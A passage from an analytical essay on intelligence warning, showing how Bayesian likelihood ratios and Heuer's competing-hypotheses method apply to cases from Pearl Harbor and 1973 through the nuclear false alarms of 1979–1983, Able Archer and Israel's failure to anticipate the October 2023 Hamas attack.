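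This reasoning is valid only if the analyst has already counted the threats. Suppose he starts with a 5 percent chance of invasion, 10 percent of a bluff and 85 percent of calm. Threats are certain if an invasion or a bluff is planned, and have a 5 percent chance otherwise. Once the threats begin, a bluff is still twice as likely as an invasion, but the probability of invasion has risen from 5 to 26 percent. If a bluffer would move troops nine times in ten, the troop movement raises it only to 35 percent. The troops do add little, but that doesn't justify going back to 5 percent.

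The Israeli analysts of 1973 had a similar problem. If they thought Egypt was holding an exercise, they could reasonably discount one more sign of a build-up, but before using that explanation they needed to keep track of how much less likely peace had become. In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of later CIA reports that used Bayes' rule, Schweitzer warns against giving any possibility a probability of zero. No later evidence can raise it, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. He told analysts to enter a very small number instead.

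### The attempts to calculate

Before testing the rule on intelligence, researchers had tried it on poker chips. One box held 60 percent red chips and the other 60 percent blue. Students drew chips from one of the boxes without knowing which, replacing each chip after drawing it. Each red chip favours the mostly red box by 3 to 2, and each blue chip favours the other box by the same ratio, so one blue cancels one red. After 56 red and 44 blue draws, the odds are about 130 to 1 in favour of the mostly red box, although almost half of the draws favoured the other. Conflicting evidence can support a firm conclusion if there is enough of it and the pieces are independent.

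The students became more confident as they drew more chips, but by much less than the rule justified. University of Michigan researchers found the same caution with invented international crises. According to Zlotnick's 1967 article, when the subjects' own likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, they typically estimated 2 to 1. If some events in a crisis repeated the evidence of others, 19 to 1 was too high and some of the caution was sensible. But each chip was separate evidence, so people do seem to infer too little from a series of weak signs.

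Edwards proposed dividing the work so that people would estimate the ratio for each piece of evidence and a computer would multiply the ratios. He had trained subjects try this on simulated crises, and found the system at least twice as efficient as its nearest rival and four or five times as efficient as a method representing current practice (the report gives both figures). Nobody knew the correct odds for these crises, so the comparison could not show that the conclusions were right. In a smaller experiment with a known answer, the divided method did far better than subjects who estimated the odds themselves, and came fairly close to the ideal calculation. Edwards also found that it might be undesirable for the people judging the evidence to see the system's current odds, because they could start to judge each sign by the trend instead of its content.

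The CIA's first trial replayed the months before it discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. Zlotnick's team began with odds of 10 to 1 against strategic missiles in January. More than 200 reports from agents and refugees had already alleged missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. The team then gave each event a likelihood ratio and its source a reliability rating. For example, reported friction between Castro and Moscow counted slightly against missiles, at 1 to 1.2 with a reliability of 0.8. A Cuban's boast that in September his country would be the buckle in a belt of bases counted in favor of missiles, at 1.5 to 1 with a reliability of 0.5. If false reports are inventions, the rule raises each ratio to the power of its reliability rating. The two signs then almost cancel, with a combined ratio of about 1.06 to 1 in favor of missiles.

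By mid-September the odds had fallen to 3 to 1 against missiles, which agreed with the official estimate at the time. By the end of the first week of October, about a week before the discovery, they were even. The September figure alone would have reassured an official, but the odds had been moving quickly toward missiles. Zlotnick thought this movement might be the most useful thing to report when the starting odds were largely a guess. He also recommended repeating the calculation with different ratios to see whether the conclusion held.

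But the trial was held in 1967, so the analysts already knew what had happened when they chose the events and the ratios, although they tried to reproduce the judgements of 1962. The refugees would have been especially hard to rate fairly. As Zlotnick saw, people disbelieved them partly because they disbelieved the whole idea of Soviet missiles in Cuba, so a low rating would have built the answer into the calculation.

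One trial avoided hindsight because it took place during a live crisis. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union might soon attack China to destroy its early nuclear capabilities. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how six senior CIA analysts from different offices estimated the chance of an attack in September. Their first answers ranged from 20 to 85 percent. Each week they listed the events that had influenced them, combined the lists, and judged how probable each event was if an attack was coming and if it was not. For comparison, they also estimated the odds of an attack directly.

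The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability had always been lower than their direct estimate. For the sixth, who had started at 85 percent, the calculated probability was always higher. Fisk counted this as a success for five analysts, but the test covered one crisis with one outcome, and all six analysts worked from the same list of events. If the Soviet Union had attacked, the same five results would have counted against the method.

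The trial was more useful for showing why the analysts disagreed. Before it, they had accused each other of ignoring facts, and nobody had a record of who had considered what. The trial revealed, for instance, that one analyst thought the Soviet premier Kosygin's visit to Peking was irrelevant, while another took it as strong evidence against war. Fisk called this a kind of accounting system.

From 1974 the CIA's Office of Political Research used Bayes' rule in regular reports on a possible North Vietnamese offensive, war between the Soviet Union and China, and war between Israel and the Arab states. Schweitzer shows that one piece of evidence normally changed an estimate only a little. An analyst who thought there was a 10 percent chance that Israel was planning to attack Syria considered a speech in which the Israeli finance minister described the economy as one of war and scarcity. The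 analyst judged the speech 99 percent likely if Israel was planning an attack and 80 percent likely if it was not, which raised the probability from 10 to 12 percent.

Schweitzer acknowledged several problems. Some analysts adjusted their ratios to get the result they wanted when the calculation made them uneasy, until the office stopped printing their names beside those results. To allow for missing signs, the office sometimes asked how likely it was that only the events on the list would occur. The reports were at least three days old when readers received them, which was too slow for a crisis. They predicted only that war would not break out, and it did not in any of the three cases during the study. The calculations moved towards "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' intuition did, which is useful but is not evidence that they would have moved towards war in time.

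Zlotnick had explained why such evidence is hard to collect. The present situation usually continues, so researchers must run many live trials for one to include a surprise, and they cannot choose the surprises in advance. The rule might also do better than intuition in one crisis and worse in the next.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) revisits Pearl Harbor with a model in which an analyst receives signals, some of them correlated, and updates the probabilities of several scenarios. The analyst must keep deciding whether to alert a leader or wait and learn more, based on those probabilities, the leader's preferences and the time needed to respond. The paper concludes that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted. It adds that the probabilities of particular attacks were fairly low, but the consequences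 were so serious that such calculations might have helped the leaders.

The more often the carriers were silent for harmless reasons, the weaker their silence was as evidence of an attack. Kimmel told the Joint Committee that their location had been uncertain for 134 days in the six months before the attack, nearly three-quarters of the time. If carriers on their way to attack would certainly be silent, and carriers near Japan were silent three-quarters of the time, the silence would raise the odds of an attack by only a third, so a very small chance would still be small. Even so, it would be evidence for an attack, whereas Layton's office treated it as evidence that the ships were at home. The argument for searching the sea north of Hawaii would rest mainly on the damage an attack could do.

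### Grabo's verdict on the numbers

Grabo thought that calculating probabilities helped mainly by making analysts separate the evidence into individual indications and compare their reasons. She did not much care whether the result was 75 or 65 percent. She said it was not unusual in warning work for one analyst to put the chance of an attack at 60 to 80 percent, a second at 35 to 45 and a third at 10 to 20. If the analysts disagreed about how reliable the reports were, she expected the mathematics to confirm their disagreement but not resolve it.

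Grabo did want analysts to state a probability, because ordinary words can hide differences in judgment. Sherman Kent of the CIA had found that colleagues who wrote estimates together understood words such as "probable" quite differently. On one scale that Grabo prints, 10 to 40 percent is "improbable", 60 to 90 is "probable" and 90 to 99 is "near certainty". The five signs in the invented case could justify any of these three terms, depending on how the analyst combined them.

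Some of Grabo's doubts were about testing the method. A replay of the Chinese intervention in the Korean War gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a major intervention by mid-November 1950. Grabo thought the best warning analysts of the time would have said perhaps 5 to 1, but she gave that figure long afterwards, so it is as open to hindsight bias as the replay. She believed the method would have improved the estimates on Korea and Czechoslovakia, where evidence was plentiful, but might not help when important facts were missing. She also doubted that it would guard against deception, since each false sign an enemy planted would add another ratio to multiply.

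Her alternative starts with the adversary's decision. She would ask whether its leaders are committed to their aim, whether force could achieve it, whether they have built up enough strength, whether they have run out of political options, and whether they would tolerate the risk. If every answer is yes, the probability of war should be high. These questions are difficult because analysts must answer them as the adversary would, which the Israelis failed to do with Sadat in 1973.

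Grabo and Edwards agreed that the odds alone are not enough to decide what to do. Edwards would multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, positive or negative, add up the results for each possible action, and choose the action with the highest total. Grabo points out that a 50 percent chance that a country will build a road to the border means something very different to a minister from a 50 percent chance that it will attack.

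### Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysts who dislike assigning numbers can use a simpler method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations across the top of a table, puts each piece of evidence in a row beneath them, and marks whether it is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then looks for evidence against each explanation and provisionally prefers the one with the least.

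The matrix below uses the invented case, with one more item. The neighbour's government announces that it is sending reservists home.

| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops, reservists, bridging equipment and radio traffic | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Foreign advisers' families leave | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Government says reservists are going home | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

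The first row does not distinguish between the explanations, so Heuer would give it little weight, however many signs it contained. This keeps analysts from counting the exercise four times. It also requires them to check, row by row, whether evidence that fits their favourite explanation fits the others equally well.

The rest of the matrix is less helpful, because each explanation has one inconsistent item and a simple count gives a tie. The items are not equally strong, though. It is hard to explain why families would fly home for an exercise, but an attacker can easily make a false announcement, as Egypt did in 1973. An analyst who allows for deception would change the bottom left entry to "consistent", which would leave attack with no inconsistent items and exercise with one. Heuer asked analysts to check how much a conclusion depended on a few critical items, and did not want the matrix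 to dictate the answer. But an analyst who only counts the entries ignores the differences in strength that likelihood ratios record.

### Does the matrix improve judgement?

Psychologists have tested Heuer's method, with mostly disappointing results. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked people to judge the cause of an explosion on an American battleship as new evidence arrived. The method made participants less likely to favour an early opinion, but only if they had no professional experience of analysis.

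Two later studies tested working analysts. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same intake who had not. Both groups estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, given how common various characteristics were in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group was slightly more accurate. The untrained group's probabilities were also more coherent, meaning they broke fewer rules of arithmetic, such as the rule that the chances of the four tribes must add up to 100 percent.

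Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the method or not, and studied their written notes. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. In another experiment, Whitesmith (2019) tested whether the method prevented people from favouring their existing view or being swayed by the order in which evidence arrived. It did not reduce the proportion of people who showed either bias.

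These tests do not rule out every use of the method. A tribe puzzle with exact figures leaves out deception, missing reports and the need to come up with explanations, and the matrix may help more with those. A study in which analysts skip steps is an imperfect test of the method, though it is a fair test of what happens when an agency teaches it.

Likelihood ratios have not clearly done better when people apply them by hand. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared Heuer's method with a procedure that led people through Bayes' rule step by step. Neither improved accuracy or helped people deal with correlated evidence, the problem in the invented case. Edwards had obtained better results when a computer did the combining, but his subjects still had to recognise when two signs overlapped, which is apparently the hard part.

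Adjusting and combining the finished estimates statistically worked much better. In the 2018 study, the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them coherent and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 percent. Averaging works because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, so it helps much less when they share a source or an assumption. An average of the American and Israeli estimates in October 1973 would mostly have counted the Israeli view twice.

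## What happens when doubtful signs are taken for an attack?

The analysts of 1941 and 1973 doubted real signs of attack. People who watch for nuclear missiles also have to fear the opposite mistake, because a government that believed a false report might start a war in response. American and Soviet computers both falsely reported attacks, and the officers on duty had minutes to decide whether to believe the reports.

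### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

After two false alarms in June 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the missile-warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that satellites looked for the heat of a missile's burning motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Most of the data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to the Pentagon, a reserve command post and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

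Many harmless things give off heat similar to a missile launch, and the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss one, so officers sorted out false indications every day. In the eighteen months to June 1980, they held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Four times they went further and called in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They never held the final type of conference, which would have included the President.

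On 9 November 1979, screens at all four command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, at least ten fighters took off, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. The attack was a simulation. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) gives the same explanation as newspapers did at the time, that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), there was no wrong tape; test software had somehow passed into the live warning display, and NORAD could not reproduce the fault.

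The agreement between the four command posts did not confirm an attack, because they were all looking at the output of one computer system. The sensor data did not support the warning. Wright credits the radar stations, which told the warning centre they saw no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists says leaders ruled out retaliation after six minutes because satellite data had not confirmed the attack.

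One alarm nearly reached President Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later told Robert Gates, a future head of the CIA, that his military assistant had woken him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

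On that June night, a SAC display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The display cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union, while a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The disagreement was evidence of a false alarm, because a real attack would have looked the same to every command post.

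Engineers blamed a faulty circuit in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles, and the circuit had replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer mentioned missiles. GAO, the congressional audit office, later found that false events were still occurring.

The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly. They were less sure that those people could have recognised a real attack that began amid stray data. The political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that the safeguards were as good as officials claimed. He argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if relations with Moscow had been worse or the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

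A Soviet test had worried officers in March 1980. A submarine exercise sent up four missiles, and Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that the possible path of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Comparing sensors could not have settled whether this was an attack, because the missiles were real. Sensors that agree can confirm a missile launch, but officers still have to judge whether it is part of an attack.

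### The two-sensor rule

American designers combined satellites with radars, which detect different physical effects, so that officers could check one against the other. This is called dual phenomenology. Reflected sunlight can resemble a rocket motor on a satellite's infrared detector, but it does not produce a radar track.

Invented figures can illustrate the rule's benefits and drawbacks. Suppose satellites raise a false alarm on one day in 100 and would miss 5 attacks in 100, radars have the same error rates, and the two systems' errors are independent.

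| When officers accept an alarm | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| When satellites alone report one | 1 day in 100 | 5 in 100 |
| When either satellites or radars do | 2 days in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| Only when both do | 1 day in 10,000 | 10 in 100 |

Requiring both sensors to agree makes false alarms a hundred times rarer and roughly doubles the number of missed attacks. The reduction in false alarms depends on the sensors being independent, and it disappears if both sets of data pass through a computer that can generate false data, as NORAD's did in 1979. SAC could recognise the error in June 1980 partly because some sensors also sent it their data directly.

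Following the rule also takes time. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and radars would have detected it several minutes after satellites did. A missile from a submarine offshore would have arrived sooner and might have destroyed radars and command posts. Soviet radars gave up to 15 minutes of warning, according to armscontrol.ru, and Soviet leaders hoped satellites would extend this to perhaps 30. Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite report would have used up most of the extra time.

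The Americans took reversible steps on weak evidence and reserved irreversible ones for strong evidence. Hart and Goldwater thought SAC was right to start the bombers' engines, since that protected the aircraft without committing anyone to an attack. After June 1980, however, SAC's duty officer had to check NORAD's data against the sensors' own data under most conditions before alerting the crews.

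Even reversible steps carry a risk if the other side can see them. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter about the 1979 alarm. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a US defence official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. William Odom, the assistant who reported the March 1980 test, argued in 1979 against launching missiles in response to electronic warnings. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough".

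### The Soviet alarms of September 1983

On 1 September 1983 Soviet officers mistook a Korean airliner for an American reconnaissance plane and had a fighter pilot shoot it down. All 269 people on board died. Chatham House, a London research institute, recounts that Soviet radar was following the American plane near the Kamchatka peninsula when the airliner, off course, crossed its path. The officers lost track of the American plane and took the airliner for it. The pilot reported flashing lights when he intercepted the airliner, but the controllers did not reconsider.

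Early on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Readings from other satellites in the same system matched the warning. Bad weather prevented a visual check. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. Investigators afterwards blamed sunlight reflected onto the satellites' infrared sensors.

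Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. He expected an American first strike to use far more than five missiles, and from more than one base. He had spent weeks fixing faults in the main computer, so he knew how it could fail. He also had no radar confirmation, but at first this was only a lack of information. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the radars would have picked up the missiles only minutes later. The lack of confirmation became a negative indication once the missiles should have appeared and had not.

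He argued from the number of missiles, which meant assuming how the enemy would behave, as the Americans had about Hawaii in 1941. The assumption was sensible, since five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. But Soviet planners also feared a strike aimed at their leaders, which might have needed fewer missiles than a disarming strike.

Pavel Podvig, on his blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), praises Petrov's decision but doubts the popular claim that it prevented a nuclear war. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three further levels would have assessed it. Soviet plans also did not allow a launch on warning alone. The General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command to make the forces ready to retaliate, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have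 happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. If he is right about the plans, Soviet leaders had accepted a rule that almost ruled out war by false alarm but required them to absorb a first strike and retaliate with the weapons that survived.

### RYaN, a programme that looked for war

The Soviet Union was also watching for the earlier stages of an attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers in a secret speech that their main objective was "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) published the text from the Ukrainian KGB archives. The programme to detect these preparations became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

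KGB offices abroad received lists of indicators, like those Grabo's colleagues used to watch the Soviet Union. Officers had to watch American bases for signs of mobilisation and find out where senior officials would evacuate and by which routes. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later published some of the instructions, which included counting lighted windows in government buildings at night and monitoring the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. Ministries keep their lights on late for many reasons, so lighted windows had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

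By Gordievsky's account, many officers did not believe an attack was coming but reported what Moscow had asked for. According to Chatham House, the inflated reports made Moscow want more. KGB officers thus had an incentive to exaggerate warnings, whereas Grabo's colleagues had an incentive to soften them. Anyone in Moscow who treated each report as separate evidence would have been counting headquarters' own fears several times.

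The KGB also had a computer model, VRYAN. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review of the period for the White House, describes it as a way to measure the balance of strength between the two sides. Business Insider quotes the review as saying that the model's database held more than 40,000 weighted elements. The model was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that striking first might be justified. Such a warning would have shown that the Soviet Union was weak, but not that the Americans were about to attack, and acting on it could have started a war.

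### How dangerous was Able Archer?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet troops had invaded West Germany. According to the board, the Soviet response was unprecedented. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, flew more reconnaissance missions, and stopped much of its other flying for about a week.

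Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert but recommended against raising American readiness. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes his recollection that the "absence of flying could always be explained". The October Revolution holiday was one explanation. By the time photographs of fully armed fighters in East Germany prompted a warning, the aircraft had been grounded for a week.

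In May 1984, US intelligence concluded in a formal estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war and that their alarming statements were propaganda. It judged that each Soviet action had a military or political purpose that was enough to explain it. The board accused the analysts of explaining away facts, a criticism much like the one made of the Israelis in 1973. For example, when some of the analysts had no evidence about a unit, they appear to have assumed that it had not raised its readiness. The analysts also admitted to lacking adequate information about the Soviet leaders' state of mind.

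A month later the CIA director sent the President a memorandum that interpreted the signs differently. He pointed to steps that were too expensive to be just for show. The army had stopped helping with the harvest and was keeping conscripts longer, and farm machinery plants were switching to tanks. Expense was a good test, but a country can take expensive steps out of long-term worry about American strength as well as fear of an imminent attack.

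The board wanted analysts to set out every major explanation and rate each one separately for its likelihood and for the harm that would follow if they wrongly rejected it. In 1984 they might have considered genuine Soviet fear less likely than propaganda or a Kremlin power struggle. They would still have had to tell the President that it was the most dangerous possibility to dismiss, and that NATO should plan its exercises with it in mind.

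Historians still dispute how close the two sides came to war. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that the story of a near-disaster depends mainly on Gordievsky's recollections, which later authors repeated. Gordievsky claimed to have seen urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November. His published documents show that RYaN existed, but none links it directly to Able Archer. Miles describes RYaN in 1983 as a research project, far from operational. Historians who have used the archives of the Soviet Union's allies tend to find much less alarm than those who rely on Western records, and Russian memoirs hardly mention the exercise. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of East German intelligence that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

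On the other side, the National Security Archive points to Andropov's speech and to Politburo-level warnings about NATO exercises in the autumn of 1983. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, argues from newer American documents that the danger was greater than historians had known. The air alert was real, so Soviet commanders took the exercise seriously. The evidence that their leaders expected an attack, or came near to launching one, is much weaker. The board wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned". Miles's case is also incomplete, since the KGB's central archives remain closed and silence in memoirs is weak evidence. But a serious fear of war would probably have left some trace in the allied archives, and so far the sceptics have the stronger case.

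If that view is right, the American analysts of 1984 reached roughly the correct conclusion by explaining away signs one at a time. Israeli analysts produced their estimate of October 1973 in much the same way, and its conclusion was disastrously wrong.

### The cases that histories of surprise leave out

Most books about warning are about attacks that happened, since these leave victims, inquiries and archives. This focus misleads readers about how to interpret the signs. A historian of Pearl Harbor or the Yom Kippur War can find out which signs appeared before the attack. But how strongly a sign points to an attack, its likelihood ratio, also depends on how often it appears when no attack follows, which the historian cannot learn from those wars alone.

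Suppose that a country masses troops on a neighbour's border in twenty separate crises and attacks in two of them. Officials offer the same harmless explanations for the build-up each time, and they are right in eighteen of the crises. A historian who studies only the two wars will see only the cases where the officials were wrong, and may conclude that they should have treated a build-up as a sign of war. A government that mobilised at every build-up would have been ready for both attacks, but it would also have responded to eighteen false alarms.

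The quiet cases are also hard to interpret when historians find them, as the May 1973 alert was. Secrecy hides other cases. Petrov's alarm became public only in the 1990s, and an American false alarm of 28 May 1980 was missing from the public record until the National Security Archive published a document that mentioned it. The false alarms that become famous are the ones that seem to have come closest to catastrophe, so they are a biased sample too. The routine conferences at NORAD are better evidence than these of how often a satellite report meant nothing.

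### Betts on inevitable failure

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that some intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the decisive mistakes usually came from the leaders who received warnings, and less often from the people who collected or analysed the information, so better organisation could help only a little. The evidence would remain ambiguous, and every reform had a drawback. A more sensitive warning system catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. If analysts always described the worst case, for instance, leaders would have to pay for constant preparations, might provoke the adversary, and would eventually stop listening.

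How sensitive a warning system should be depends on the harm that each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that a surprise attack on an unprepared country would do twenty times as much harm as a needless mobilisation, and that mobilising would prevent that harm. The government should then mobilise once the odds of an attack exceed 1 to 20, or a little under 5 percent. Launching nuclear missiles requires much stronger evidence than mobilising, because a launch on a false alarm would cause the catastrophe that the warning system exists to prevent. A country whose submarines can still retaliate after an attack loses much less by waiting, so it can demand near certainty before launching.

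Betts concluded that governments should improve warning where they can but also prepare to survive its failure. The Soviet plan to retaliate only after explosions on Soviet soil is an extreme example. His argument is convincing about the long run, but it doesn't excuse any particular failure. Zeira could have left Israel's listening devices on throughout the first week of October 1973, and Washington could have told Kimmel about the requests for ship positions. Neither step would have required accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, as adding a second type of sensor can.

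## Did warning improve after 1973?

After the Yom Kippur War, Israel reorganised its intelligence agencies so that a single confident assessment could not again stop contrary evidence from reaching the government. On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Egyptian and Syrian attack, Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, led thousands of attackers through the border barrier. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage, although Israel had held a version of the attack plan for five years.

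### What Israel changed

The army told its regional commands to produce assessments that competed with those of Military Intelligence. The Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the Shin Bet (the domestic security agency) set up their own research departments. Kuperwasser (2007) describes the system in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. He had headed Military Intelligence's research division until the year before, so he had some interest in presenting it well.

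Military Intelligence also created a devil's advocate office, whose officers wrote papers against the research division's assessments and sent them directly to the head of Military Intelligence and the main decision-makers. They also described sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Any analyst could write a "different opinion" memo criticising their own department's conclusions, and Kuperwasser says senior officers did not hold this against the writer.

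These measures addressed the ways analysts had explained away the evidence in 1973. The research departments would give ministers a second interpretation. The devil's advocate would question the belief behind a set of harmless explanations. Nobody had to defend that belief when analysts discussed each sign separately. With the memos, the analysts who expected war in October 1973 could have put that on record.

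Kuperwasser's account also gives reasons to doubt that warning improved. Only Military Intelligence had the means to assemble the whole picture, so its rivals were never its equals. Analysts seldom wrote the memos. He suggests the official assessment may already have included their opinions, but they may also have thought a memo would achieve nothing. The Agranat Commission's proposal for an intelligence adviser to the prime minister had little effect. The agencies let it be known that they would isolate anyone who took the post, and prime ministers did not want someone between them and the agencies.

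INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a Hebrew history of the devil's advocate office published in 2023. The office was meant to unsettle analysts, which damaged its relations with them and could get it excluded from their discussions. It was tiny compared with the organisation it criticised, and the gap widened as the volume of data grew. Research papers also often did not state their claims clearly enough for the office to challenge them. The office was most effective when the head of Military Intelligence trusted the person who ran it, so its influence depended on the official whose organisation it was supposed to challenge. Similar efforts in the Shin Bet and the Mossad failed.

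### The plan that Israel captured

The Shin Bet's inquiry, published in March 2025, found that Israel had obtained Hamas's attack plan, The Promise of Judgement Day, in two versions, in 2018 and 2022 (summarised in Michigan Public's *What went wrong?*, 2025). The second version, which Israeli officers called Jericho Wall, was much more detailed. It described a surprise assault to overrun the army's Gaza Division and attack Israeli territory.

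Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* draws on testimony to a panel that the army appointed to examine what happened to the document. Most senior officers who discussed it thought it described the forces Hamas hoped to build rather than an attack it was about to make. Southern Command, which was responsible for the Gaza border, had imagined at worst several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. In November 2022, one of its conference summaries devoted one of its roughly sixty pages to a large above-ground assault, which it called a raid. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he did not know about the plan until after the attack, although he had previously commanded both Military Intelligence and Southern Command.

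Armies do write plans they cannot yet carry out, so the harmless reading was possible. But analysts can also use a captured plan to list the steps to expect, and few indicator lists have had a better source. Hamas was taking some of these steps. Its fighters practised seizing replicas of Israeli communities and bases. A later review led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, found that in the year before the attack Hamas had improved its ability to breach the barrier and to hit observation systems near the border with rockets and explosive drones. The army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan twice in 2022 and took no further action because no new intelligence had arrived.

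Two or three junior non-commissioned officers insisted that the plan was real. One of them, known as V., served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Shortly before the attack, V. warned senior intelligence officers, including the Gaza Division's, that Hamas had trained for the plan and that "it is no longer a plan only on paper". The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) printed the e-mail. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that the division's intelligence officer is considered to have firmly rejected the scenario.

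The army also tried a new form of devil's advocacy. In the weeks before the attack, it set up "red teams" to question the prevailing view of Hamas. At the end of September they reported that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation, which largely matched that view. Their next conclusions were due in November.

Some evidence supported that view. Hamas had stayed out of recent fighting between Israel and another armed group, Islamic Jihad, and Israeli officials thought that permits for Gazans to work in Israel gave Hamas a reason to keep the peace. But Hamas's restraint was consistent with deception as well as deterrence. JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*, an article by a former lieutenant colonel in Military Intelligence, argues that Sinwar knew what the Israelis believed and worked to reinforce it.

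### The night of 6 October

On the evening of 5 October 2023, Hamas members in Gaza began switching on Israeli SIM cards, and they had activated 45 by two hours before the attack. The Israeli army's inquiry, published in February 2025, covers the last night in detail. According to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, intelligence officers received five warning signs and found a plausible explanation for each, mainly that similar things had happened before.

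| What the Israelis noticed | How they explained it |
|---|---|
| The attack plan, in 2018 and 2022 | A description of forces that Hamas hoped to build |
| 45 SIM cards, from the evening of 5 October | Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time in 2022 |
| Emergency preparations and suspicious movements of rockets | Hamas feared assassinations, after a leak from an Israeli cabinet meeting |
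| A quiet border on Friday 6 October | A welcome rest after a summer of riots |

Israeli analysts needed several unconnected explanations for the warning signs in 1973, but in 2023 one was almost enough. If Hamas feared an Israeli strike, it might alert its men, move its rockets and switch on its phones. The fear was plausible because the leak was real. If the officers had known nothing else, they could reasonably have treated the three signs as little more than one. But they should have compared this explanation with an attack that Hamas had rehearsed and whose plan Israel had. Halevi, who had the final decision, did not know the plan existed.

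The analysts' comparison with 2022 was weak evidence that the SIM cards of 2023 were harmless. One earlier case is little evidence of how often a sign occurs in peacetime, and the SIM cards of 2022 may have been part of preparations for a real attack. Ynet reports elsewhere that Hamas first intended to attack during the Jewish holidays in the autumn of 2022 and postponed the attack to prepare its elite force better. Accounts of the postponed attacks disagree about the dates, so this is only a possibility. The Israelis knew nothing of any postponement at the time.

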